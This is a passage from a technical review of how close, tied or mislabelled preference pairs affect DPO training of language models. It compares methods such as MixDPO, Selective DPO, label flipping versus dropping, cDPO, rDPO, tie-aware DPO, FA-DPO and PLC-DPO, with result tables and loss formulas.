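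| Model | Before DPO | Two good responses | Two poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

If the scores are right, every rejected response in the "two good responses" column is a false negative. Training on those pairs made Llama slightly worse and Mistral slightly better, and both results were close to those from the poor pairs. These are small differences between low win rates. The same untrained Llama model has a win rate of 3.73% in one of the paper's tables and 3.43% in another. With only 2,000 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed moderate harm.

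### Imitating the chosen response

Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs are still useful if the model learns from them differently. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest and uses DPO on those at least half a point apart. It then switches to ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. Because this stage leaves out the rejected responses, it doesn't directly make the model less likely to produce an acceptable one.

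Their cleanest comparison keeps the first stage of training the same and changes only what happens to the closest pairs. The model either continues with DPO on those pairs, stops training, or learns to imitate their chosen responses. Imitation gave the best length-controlled win rate and lowered the uncorrected win rate only slightly.

The benefit disappeared when they applied imitation to more of the data:

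| Training of Llama-3-8B | Pairs imitated | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, imitation below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, imitation below 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, imitation below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Imitation only | All | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The result also depends on the benchmark and on how one measures closeness. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, MixDPO with Llama scored 16.6%, below the 20.4% for plain DPO. When Pang and colleagues used a reward model's margins in place of the original ratings, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.1%, again below plain DPO.

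They attribute the harm from close pairs to likelihood displacement, which imitation avoids. Their comparisons give this explanation little support. DPOP and DPO+NLL, two losses designed to prevent displacement, had length-controlled win rates of 4.5% and 4.3%. Training on half the data, selected by Razin and colleagues' CHES score, gave 6.2%. All three are below plain DPO's 9.4%, although better settings might have helped them.

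A short supervised stage could also help for reasons unrelated to close pairs. Pang and colleagues note that it counteracts the drift towards long answers. Imitating the same number of chosen responses from wide-margin pairs would test this. They ran a similar test, swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that the model used DPO on the closest pairs and imitated the chosen responses from the next-closest. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. So the choice of pairs matters, but DPO on the closest pairs may have done damage, or imitating the next-closest ones may have been less useful.

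Success with imitation is also weak evidence that the labels were right. If two responses are half a point apart and the label is flipped, the model copies a response that is only slightly worse, so imitation would work about as well on arbitrary labels as on correct ones.

### Pairs that are difficult to learn

Some pairs are hard for a model to learn whatever their margin. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated each pair's DPO loss under the model that had not trained on it. They averaged the results over three random splits. A high loss means that a model trained on other pairs doesn't predict this pair's label well.

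They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, including UltraFeedback. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback produced better models than training on the whole dataset. Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs. This method, which they call Selective DPO, raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

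Pang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran Selective DPO on Llama. The uncorrected win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method favours.

Leaving out hard pairs also lowered Mistral's score on a test of school mathematics, from 30.4% after ordinary DPO to 14.5% after Selective DPO, though Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score was 28.6%.

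Difficulty is not the same as closeness, so Selective DPO is only indirect evidence about near misses. Gao and colleagues compared the score margins of easy, medium and difficult pairs, using both GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM, and the three groups overlapped heavily. Pang and colleagues, though, report a clear correlation between difficulty and closeness in UltraFeedback.

Its examples do show what a set of troublesome pairs can contain. One prompt of medium difficulty asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The label correctly favors the response with the right total over one with a wrong total, but a small model has trouble telling them apart. One of the most difficult prompts asks for punctuation in a short travel headline. The rejected response is the punctuated headline, while the chosen one adds a long description of the ferry route. Gao and colleagues regard this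 label as wrong.

They argue that most difficult pairs are like the sum, correctly labelled but beyond the model's capacity. To test this, they flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in the second, smaller dataset. The model still got worse when it reached those pairs. But if a share $w$ of the labels was already wrong, flipping them all leaves a share $1-w$ wrong, so 35% wrong labels would become 65%. Flipping helps only if more than half the labels are wrong, and on a tie it replaces one arbitrary label with another. The test shows that most of the hard pairs did not have flipped labels, but many still could have.

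A more selective correction gives better evidence. When Gao and colleagues flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that disagreed with ArmoRM's scores, the length-controlled win rate rose by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. This suggests that reversed labels were a minor problem, provided that ArmoRM can identify them. Flipping labels can't correct ties, where neither response is better.

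They also trained models of three sizes on increasing shares of the data, from easy to hard. Performance peaked with the easiest 64% of pairs for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. This favours the capacity explanation, because whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the model's size. However, each model had its own difficulty ranking, and larger models may be better at ranking mislabelled pairs last, which would also make performance peak at a larger share of the data.

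### Does the chosen response explain the margin results?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model from best to worst, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. These are the results for UltraFeedback, with the average margin calculated from the mean scores they report:

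| Chosen | Rejected | Average margin | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8% |

Using better rejected responses cut the margin from 7.6 to 2.3 but lowered the model's score by only 2.9 points. Using worse chosen responses lowered it by up to 10.7 points. The margin alone is a poor predictor of model quality, since choosing the "best" response over a "high" one produced a better model than choosing a "high" response over the "worst", despite having less than half the margin.

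Another of their experiments separates the two effects. Training on pairs with an average margin of 1.34 gave a win rate of 28.4%. Replacing the chosen responses with slightly better ones, while keeping the same rejected responses, raised it to 31.6%. Replacing the rejected responses with worse ones as well raised it to 33.0%. About 70% of the 4.6-point gain came from improving the chosen responses, but someone who compared only the first and last datasets might credit the margin, which grew from 1.34 to 3.54.

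The same thing could have happened in Pang and colleagues' three bands. Here the better chosen responses scored only 0.58 higher on average, so even a modest difference in quality between the bands could have produced a visible drop in win rate.

The quality of the chosen response probably doesn't explain everything. If it did, the tied pairs of good responses should have clearly beaten the tied pairs of poor ones, and with Llama they did not. Xiao and colleagues also saw win rates fall steeply as the rejected response approached the top score, even though the chosen response stayed the same.

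Pan and colleagues did not test pairs that close. If their reward model is calibrated, a margin of 2.3 means the chosen response wins 91% of the time, and a margin of 1.34 means 79%. In the tablecloth example, the closest pair had a margin of 0.05 and a win probability of 51%. These results would all be consistent if the rejected response mattered little until it was nearly as good as the chosen one. At that point, a model can learn almost nothing from the pair, however good the chosen response is.

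The quality of the chosen responses may also explain why imitation works in some studies and fails in others. Pan and colleagues trained a model only to imitate their best UltraFeedback responses, and its win rate rose from 12.7% to 35.8%. A version of DPO that used the same chosen responses, with the model's own current answers as the rejected ones, reached 37.6%. When Pang and colleagues trained a model to imitate all the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, its win rate fell almost to zero. They suspect that the dataset's standard chosen responses are poor material for imitation. Pan and colleagues had instead picked the best of several responses from different sources.

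### Flipping labels on purpose

Another way to study wrong labels is to add them deliberately. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. They sampled pairs of responses from a small language model, labelled them with the reward model, added errors at a chosen rate and trained the small model with DPO. The tasks were summarization and helpful dialogue. They also used the reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model before training.

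They added errors in three ways. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise flips a label with probability $\sigma(-\Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the true scores and $\gamma$ sets the overall error rate. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each score before comparing them. The last two both concentrate the errors in close pairs. For summaries, an overall error rate of 20% required $\gamma = 0.9$, which gives these chances of a flip:

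| Gap between the true scores | Random noise | Stochastic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 44% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% |

When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time. The three kinds of noise lowered the win rate by about the same amount at the same overall error rate.

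So random flips seem to be a fair substitute for concentrated ones when estimating total damage, but they are a poor guide to what to do about close pairs. Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried training only on pairs where the true scores implied at least 80% confidence in the winner, a gap of about 1.4. This filter removed more than half the data. It consistently improved the model when the errors were concentrated in close pairs, but didn't help when they were random.

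Under random noise, close pairs had no more errors than other pairs, and leaving them out brought no benefit. Leaving them out helped only when they held most of the errors. In this simulation, close pairs seem to have been harmful because of wrong labels rather than because the responses were similar in quality. Similarity could still have done a small amount of harm, since losing so much data could have hidden the benefit of removing close pairs.

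The simulation is simpler than real preference data. Every pair has a true winner, so there are no ties, and the simulation doesn't identify which losing responses are worse but still acceptable. The language model had only 770 million parameters. The errors had no consistent direction, whereas Cho and colleagues found that flips favouring shorter responses did far more damage than random ones.

Reward models appear even more tolerant of random flips. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy on test pairs.

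These percentages understate the models' losses a little, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, a loss of about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 79% was for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, all four models kept at least 93% of their peak accuracy.

The equation for noisy feedback given earlier shows why random flips reduce accuracy so little. With an error rate of 30% in each direction, a true preference of 90% becomes 66%, and one of 55% becomes 52%. Every preference moves towards 50%, but none crosses it, so a reward model with enough data can still rank the responses correctly, though with less confidence. Shen and colleagues found that their models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5 as noise increased. On UltraFeedback, the flips improved calibration,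 presumably because the models had been overconfident.

Errors concentrated in close pairs affect a model differently from random flips across all pairs. If annotators guess on close pairs and judge wide pairs correctly, they will prefer each response in a close pair 50% of the time, so those labels contain no information about which is better. The model's accuracy on a test set of mostly wide pairs would barely change. Its tolerance of 30% random flips is therefore little evidence that it can learn from close pairs.

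### What reward models learn about ties

Ideally, a reward model would give two equally good responses equal scores. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues checked this on 500 held-out pairs from each of their two datasets. For each pair, they recorded the win probability the reward model gave the response it scored higher. The table compares pairs on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice with pairs that most annotators called a tie.

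| Reward model | Test data | Raters agreed on a winner | Most raters called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Trained on majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Trained on every rater's label | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Trained on every rater's label | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |

This measure can't fall below 50%, and any random error in the scores raises it, so a result of exactly 50% was unlikely. Still, 76% is a firm preference on pairs where most people had none. The strongest model in the table showed almost as firm a preference on ties as on pairs with a clear winner.

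Training on every rater's label helped, but much of the change was a general drop in the model's confidence. On MultiPref, its confidence fell from 16 to 8 points above 50% for ties, and from 29 to 17 points above 50% for pairs with an agreed winner.

These errors affect every experiment that sorts pairs by a reward model's margin. A win probability of 76% corresponds to a margin of about 1.15, so many true ties would end up in the moderately wide band instead of the close one. Comparing the two bands would then understate the harm that ties do.

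### Separating hard pairs from mislabelled ones

A small margin can mean that one response is slightly better and the pair is correctly labeled, or that the label is wrong or arbitrary. The experiments above mostly used a mixture of both kinds of pair, so either kind could explain a bad result. A developer should keep the correctly labeled pairs, perhaps for a larger model, and fix the labels on the others.

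The separating experiment would relabel a set of close pairs and train on them with the same loss. The panel procedure from the audit described earlier would work. The developer keeps the pairs on which the panel picks a winner, finds a third, clearly worse response to each prompt, and builds three training sets:

| Training set | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | Original winner | Original loser |
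| Relabelled | Panel's winner | Panel's loser |
| Distant | Panel's winner | The clearly worse response |

All three training runs use the same prompts, starting model, $\beta$ and number of steps. The first two sets contain the same responses, so any difference between the resulting models comes from the labels. The second and third sets have the same chosen responses, so the quality of those responses can't explain a difference between their models. If wrong labels cause the harm, the model trained on the relabelled set should do about as well as the one trained on the distant set, and the model trained on the original labels should do worse. If closeness causes the harm, relabelling should help little.

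Pairs that the panel calls tied need a separate test. The developer could add them to the relabelled set with random labels and see whether the model gets worse.

To measure the harm from rejecting acceptable responses, the developer would split the relabelled set by whether the panel had accepted the loser, then compare models trained on each half. The labels are correct in both halves, so mislabelling can't explain a difference between the models. An ordinary win rate might miss this harm, since a model needs only one good answer per prompt to win. It would be better to sample many answers to each test prompt and have people count how many are acceptable and how many are distinct.

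The experiment would need a lot of labels. In the illustrative audit, the panels picked a winner in 135 of 200 close pairs. At that rate, 5,000 usable pairs would take about 7,400 panels of five people, or 37,000 individual judgements. The experiment would also need a more precise evaluation than most of these studies had. Pang and colleagues report a standard error of 1.3 points for their DPO model on AlpacaEval 2. The difference between two such models would have a standard error of up to about 1.9 points, which is larger than some of these effects. More test prompts and several training runs per set would reduce that error.

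Relabelling also changes which pairs remain. If a panel can agree on a winner, the two responses are probably further apart than their scores implied, so the relabelled pairs would be somewhat easier than a typical near miss. Gao, Alon and Metzler's simulation avoids this problem because its reward model supplies a true order for every pair. An inexpensive first version of the experiment would train models in that simulation on close pairs with perfect labels, the same pairs with concentrated errors, and wide pairs with the same chosen responses.

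## Correcting, softening or dropping doubtful pairs

A developer who doubts a pair can drop it, flip its label, mark it as a tie, or soften the label so that it has less influence on training. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the pair.

| Repair | Flipped label | Tie | Worse but acceptable loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Removes the error, loses the comparison | Stops an arbitrary push | Spares a good response, loses a correct ranking |
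| Flip the label | Fixes it | Swaps one arbitrary label for another | Turns a correct label into a wrong one |
| Mark it as a tie | Removes the error, loses the ranking | Fixes it | Stops the model separating the two, loses the ranking |
| Soften the label | Reduces the damage | Fixes it if the target is 50% | Limits the push |

No repair in the table fully suits an acceptable response that was rejected, because the preference label is correct and the harm comes from how much training lowers that response's probability. MixDPO avoids lowering it by training the model to imitate only the chosen response, and the extension to hard preference sampling treats a second valid answer as a winner too.

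### Why dropping usually beats flipping

The detector in the earlier example flagged 2,150 of 10,000 pairs. Of these, 800 had wrong labels and 1,350 had right ones. It missed another 200 wrong labels. Flipping every flagged pair corrects the 800 wrong labels but makes the 1,350 right ones wrong. With the 200 it missed, that leaves 1,550 wrong labels, so the error rate rises from 10% to 15.5%. Dropping the flagged pairs leaves 7,850 pairs with 200 wrong labels, an error rate of about 2.5%, but also discards 1,350 correctly labeled pairs.

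Flipping the flagged labels helps only when most of them are wrong. Here, that would require the detector to flag fewer than 9% of the correct labels, rather than 15%.

*Clean First, Align Later* compares the two treatments in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each method, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged 200 pairs of answers, and a reward model not used in the cleaning scored the answers separately.

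Five of the detectors had two versions, one that drops flagged pairs and one that flips them. Dropping gave a higher average reward than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows three of these detectors. One is GPT-4o as a single judge, and the other two use the votes of six public reward models.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
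| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o opposes the label: drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o opposes the label: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of the six oppose it: drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the six oppose it: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six oppose it: drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six oppose it: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

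Dropping pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. With other losses, it raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of loss and dataset. The vote is also cheaper than using GPT-4o, which would cost about $350 to score HH-RLHF. Scoring it with all six models took under six hours on four GPUs.

The paper attributes the committee's advantage to pairs in which both responses are harmful. GPT-4o has to pick one, so it keeps such a pair about half the time, while six models give mixed votes and are supposedly more likely to remove it. But if each of the six models voted at random, at least four would oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than GPT-4o. A simpler explanation is that six models together make fewer mistakes than one judge. The committee's preferences may also resemble those of the reward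 model that scored the answers. Two other reward models mostly agreed with the ranking, but one of them has the same design as a committee member.

Flipping the label did comparatively well when all six models opposed it, giving better results than dropping the pair on two of the four datasets. This fits the arithmetic above, because a flag is most likely to be right when all six models agree. The PKU-SafeRLHF results are harder to explain. Dropping the pairs that all six models opposed halved the reward, but dropping the larger set that most of them opposed, which includes those pairs, raised it. The table has no error bars, and some of its gaps may be due to chance differences between training runs.

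Dropping flagged pairs may help partly because it removes poor prompts, regardless of whether the labels are right. The researchers read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the labels on such pairs can't help. Keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts, without considering labels, also worked better than using the uncleaned data on three datasets, though only just on HelpSteer2.

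Two detectors let the user choose what share of pairs to drop. The researchers tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and concluded that the best share is between 20% and 30%. GPT-4o's judgments give some support for this, since 20% or 30% did best in five of eight cases. The average reward gives little support, since 10% did best in four of the eight, including both UltraFeedback cases. A share that suits HH-RLHF could remove good pairs from a cleaner dataset.

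PrefCleanBench measures only how well the trained model performs. It can't measure how many errors a method caught or how many correct labels it wrongly flagged, because nobody knows the correct labels.

### One error rate for the whole dataset

Instead of picking out individual pairs, a developer can change the loss so that it treats every label as possibly wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a label is wrong, and let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss at implicit margin $m$. The loss with the label reversed is then $\ell(-m)$. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes the two:

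$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

This is the earlier average loss over many labels, with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of $p$, so even a single label now has a finite target margin, $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is 2.2, and training reduces any margin above it.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing biases the result. If everyone prefers one response but 10% of the labels are wrong, cDPO still aims for 90% confidence. Their alternative, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the reversed loss and rescales:

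$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 1, and each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The DPO loss is 0.313 if the label is right and 1.313 if it is wrong. The corresponding rDPO losses are 0.188 and 1.438. The average rDPO loss over random label errors is $0.9 \times 0.188 + 0.1 \times 1.438 = 0.313$, which equals the DPO loss with a correct label.

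The two losses change the weight of a pair in opposite directions. For cDPO the weight is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, and for rDPO it is $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Implicit margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

rDPO pushes harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. The push never fades, because the weight stays above 0.125 however wide the margin grows, and the loss on a single label falls below zero without limit. That makes rDPO a poor choice for acceptable losers, which it goes on pushing down long after the model has fitted their labels.

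Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true scores. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. rDPO again came first and cDPO last on HH-RLHF, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1.

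rDPO did less well in PrefCleanBench, where its average reward on the uncleaned data was lower than DPO's on all four datasets. Dropping pairs by majority vote raised rDPO's reward on all four, so cleaning still helped when training with rDPO.

The film-review test also left out the hardest pairs, because Chowdhury and colleagues removed every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less before adding errors. They then flipped labels at random, with the same probability for every remaining pair. In real data, errors are probably concentrated in close pairs, and a single $\varepsilon$ can't represent an error rate that varies between pairs.

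In the earlier dataset, raters agree on 95% of the easy half and guess on the tied half. About 2.6% of the labels are wrong in the easy half and 50% in the tied half, or 26% overall. With $\varepsilon = 0.26$, cDPO's target margin is about 1 for every pair, but the tied pairs need a margin of 0 and the easy pairs need about 3.6. Setting $\varepsilon$ from the overall error rate therefore makes the model overconfident on tied pairs and underconfident on easy ones.

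rDPO cannot handle the tied half's 50% error rate, because its formula divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is zero at that rate. It deteriorates well before that point because, according to the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, it needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels.

| Error rate | Weight added to every pair | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
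|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2 | 25 times |
| 49% | 24.5 | 2,500 times |

A single rater's label on the closest tablecloth pair flips 49% of the time. If the rate were 50%, no change to the loss could recover which response is better. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, treat mislabelling and uncertainty as different types of noise, which a single flip rate doesn't distinguish.

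### Recording a tie as a tie

Developers who know which pairs are tied can train on that information if the preference model allows a tie. Chen and colleagues built two versions of DPO in this way, from the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models introduced earlier. With their setting, in which evenly matched responses tie half the time, the formulas reduce to

$$\text{Rao–Kupper:}\quad P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \log 3), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 8\,\sigma(m-\log 3)\,\sigma(-m-\log 3)$$

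$$\text{Davidson:}\quad P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$$

where a win means that the chosen response beats the rejected one. At this setting, the Davidson model behaves like two judges who each pick the chosen response with probability $\sigma(m/2)$ and declare a tie when they disagree.

| Implicit margin | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
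|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded outcome. Training on a recorded win widens the margin in the winner's favor, while training on a recorded tie moves the margin toward zero, whichever response is ahead. At a margin of 1, the gradient from a tie is about three times as large under Rao–Kupper as under Davidson.

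Chen and colleagues tested both tie versions of DPO on translation and summarization. For translation, they matched each tied pair with a clear pair, made up of the best and worst translations of the same sentence, so half the training pairs were ties. Adding ties to the training data for ordinary DPO made its translations and summaries worse. The tie versions, trained on the same mix of pairs, did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

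Marking ties did not clearly improve quality over dropping them, but it did change how the models treated new ties. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the implicit margins on held-out translation pairs for models trained with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties dropped | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties labelled as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
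| Rao–Kupper, ties marked | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, ties marked | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

When ties were dropped from the data, the average margin on tied pairs was close to zero only because strong preferences in both directions cancelled out. Marking ties, unlike dropping them, teaches a model to be indifferent between equally good answers.

Labeling a pair as a tie does not prevent likelihood displacement, because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. A tie label also does not distinguish two good responses from two bad ones. In the translation data, for example, the closest two of 32 versions could have been equally bad.

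### Setting the doubt pair by pair

If a dataset has several votes per pair, or calibrated scores, a developer can use cDPO with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair. For the four tablecloth pairs, the chances that a rater disagrees with the label are 49%, 40%, 31% and 18%. The cDPO targets are then 0.05, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5, which equal the score margins, so the target is larger when the rejected response is much worse than the chosen one. An overconfident reward model would set these targets too high.

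Another option is to reduce the weight of a close pair without changing its target. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model on some of the human labels, let it relabel the remaining pairs, and multiply each pair's loss by

$$2\,\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the small model's scores. If it gave the tablecloth answers the scores used earlier, the weights would be 0.02, 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64. This comes close to dropping the nearest pair. Afzali and colleagues report that a model trained this way with 20% of the human labels outperformed ordinary DPO with all of them. But a weight only slows the push, and the loss still has no finite target.

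Both approaches need votes or scores from somewhere. FA-DPO, short for flipping-aware DPO, estimates the chance of an error during training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

where $\varepsilon_x$ is the estimated chance that an outside cause, such as distraction, reversed this pair's label. A logistic regression predicts it from three features: the lengths of the responses, how probable the model finds them, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

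In FA-DPO, a pair's weight depends on both the estimate $\varepsilon_x$ and the margin. If the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one, at a margin of −3, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95. FA-DPO gives it 0.26 if $\varepsilon_x = 0.1$ and 0.06 if $\varepsilon_x = 0.3$. At $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ the weight is zero, which effectively drops the pair, and above 0.5 it is negative, which effectively flips the label.

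The features are symmetric in the two responses, so swapping the label leaves $\varepsilon_x$ unchanged. The regression can learn that labels on a certain kind of pair are unreliable, but it can't identify which of them are wrong. The method suits errors with a consistent cause, like the flips favouring shorter responses that were so harmful in the GAPO experiments.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on errors of this sort. They scored each pair with a logistic rule built from the same features, flipped every pair above a threshold, and gave FA-DPO only the length features to find the pattern. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs in which the implicit margin favours the better response, and the win rate is against the model before preference training.

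| Measure | Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Win rate | 0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Win rate | 40% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |

When 40% of the labels were flipped, FA-DPO was far better at ranking responses, but its lead in win rate was much smaller. With the original labels, it had no lead in win rate. The lead was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 68.5% with FA-DPO when 40% of the labels were flipped, compared with 56.1% with either DPO or cDPO.

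These results provide little evidence about near misses, because Xu and colleagues removed pairs with a score margin of 0.5 or less before adding the flips. The flips also followed the kind of rule that FA-DPO is designed to detect. With real annotators, a pattern linked to length may be a preference rather than an error. The proof that the regression finds the right error rates assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences.

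### Sorting pairs by the model's own margin

PLC-DPO, for posterior label correction, treats each pair as clean, flipped or tied and decides between them while the model trains. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, start with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training. After that, the method does the following at each step:

1. It standardises each pair's implicit margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result is $z$.
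2. It turns $z$ into three weights that add up to 1. A high $z$ favours "clean", a low one "flipped", and one near zero adds to "tied".
3. It combines three losses in those proportions: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.
4. It blends the result with ordinary DPO, relying on the correction more when one weight clearly dominates.

The weights are

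$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_{\text{c}}\,e^{z/\tau_{\text{d}}}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_{\text{f}}\,e^{-z/\tau_{\text{d}}}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_{\text{t}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_{\text{t}}}$$

where the three constants $\pi$ set the starting preference for each state, and $\tau_{\text{d}}$ and $\tau_{\text{t}}$ control how sharply the weights respond. With equal constants and the default settings of 0.55 and 1.15, a pair at $z = -2$ is over 99% "flipped". A pair at $z = 0$ gets a third of each, and the method falls back on ordinary DPO.

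Because $z$ compares a pair with the average, it can be low even when the model's ranking matches the label. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a $z$ of −1.5. That counts as evidence of a flip, even though the model ranks the pair as labeled. Near misses with correct labels are likely to have low values like this, since models learn them slowly. A larger constant for "clean" reduces the risk but also makes real flips harder to catch.

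Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other robust methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. A reward model judged each method's answers against those of a DPO model trained on the same data. PLC-DPO had the highest mean win rate, 60.5%, with rDPO next at 55.5%. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO |
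|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 45.4% | 59.6% |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3% | 78.9% | 39.0% |
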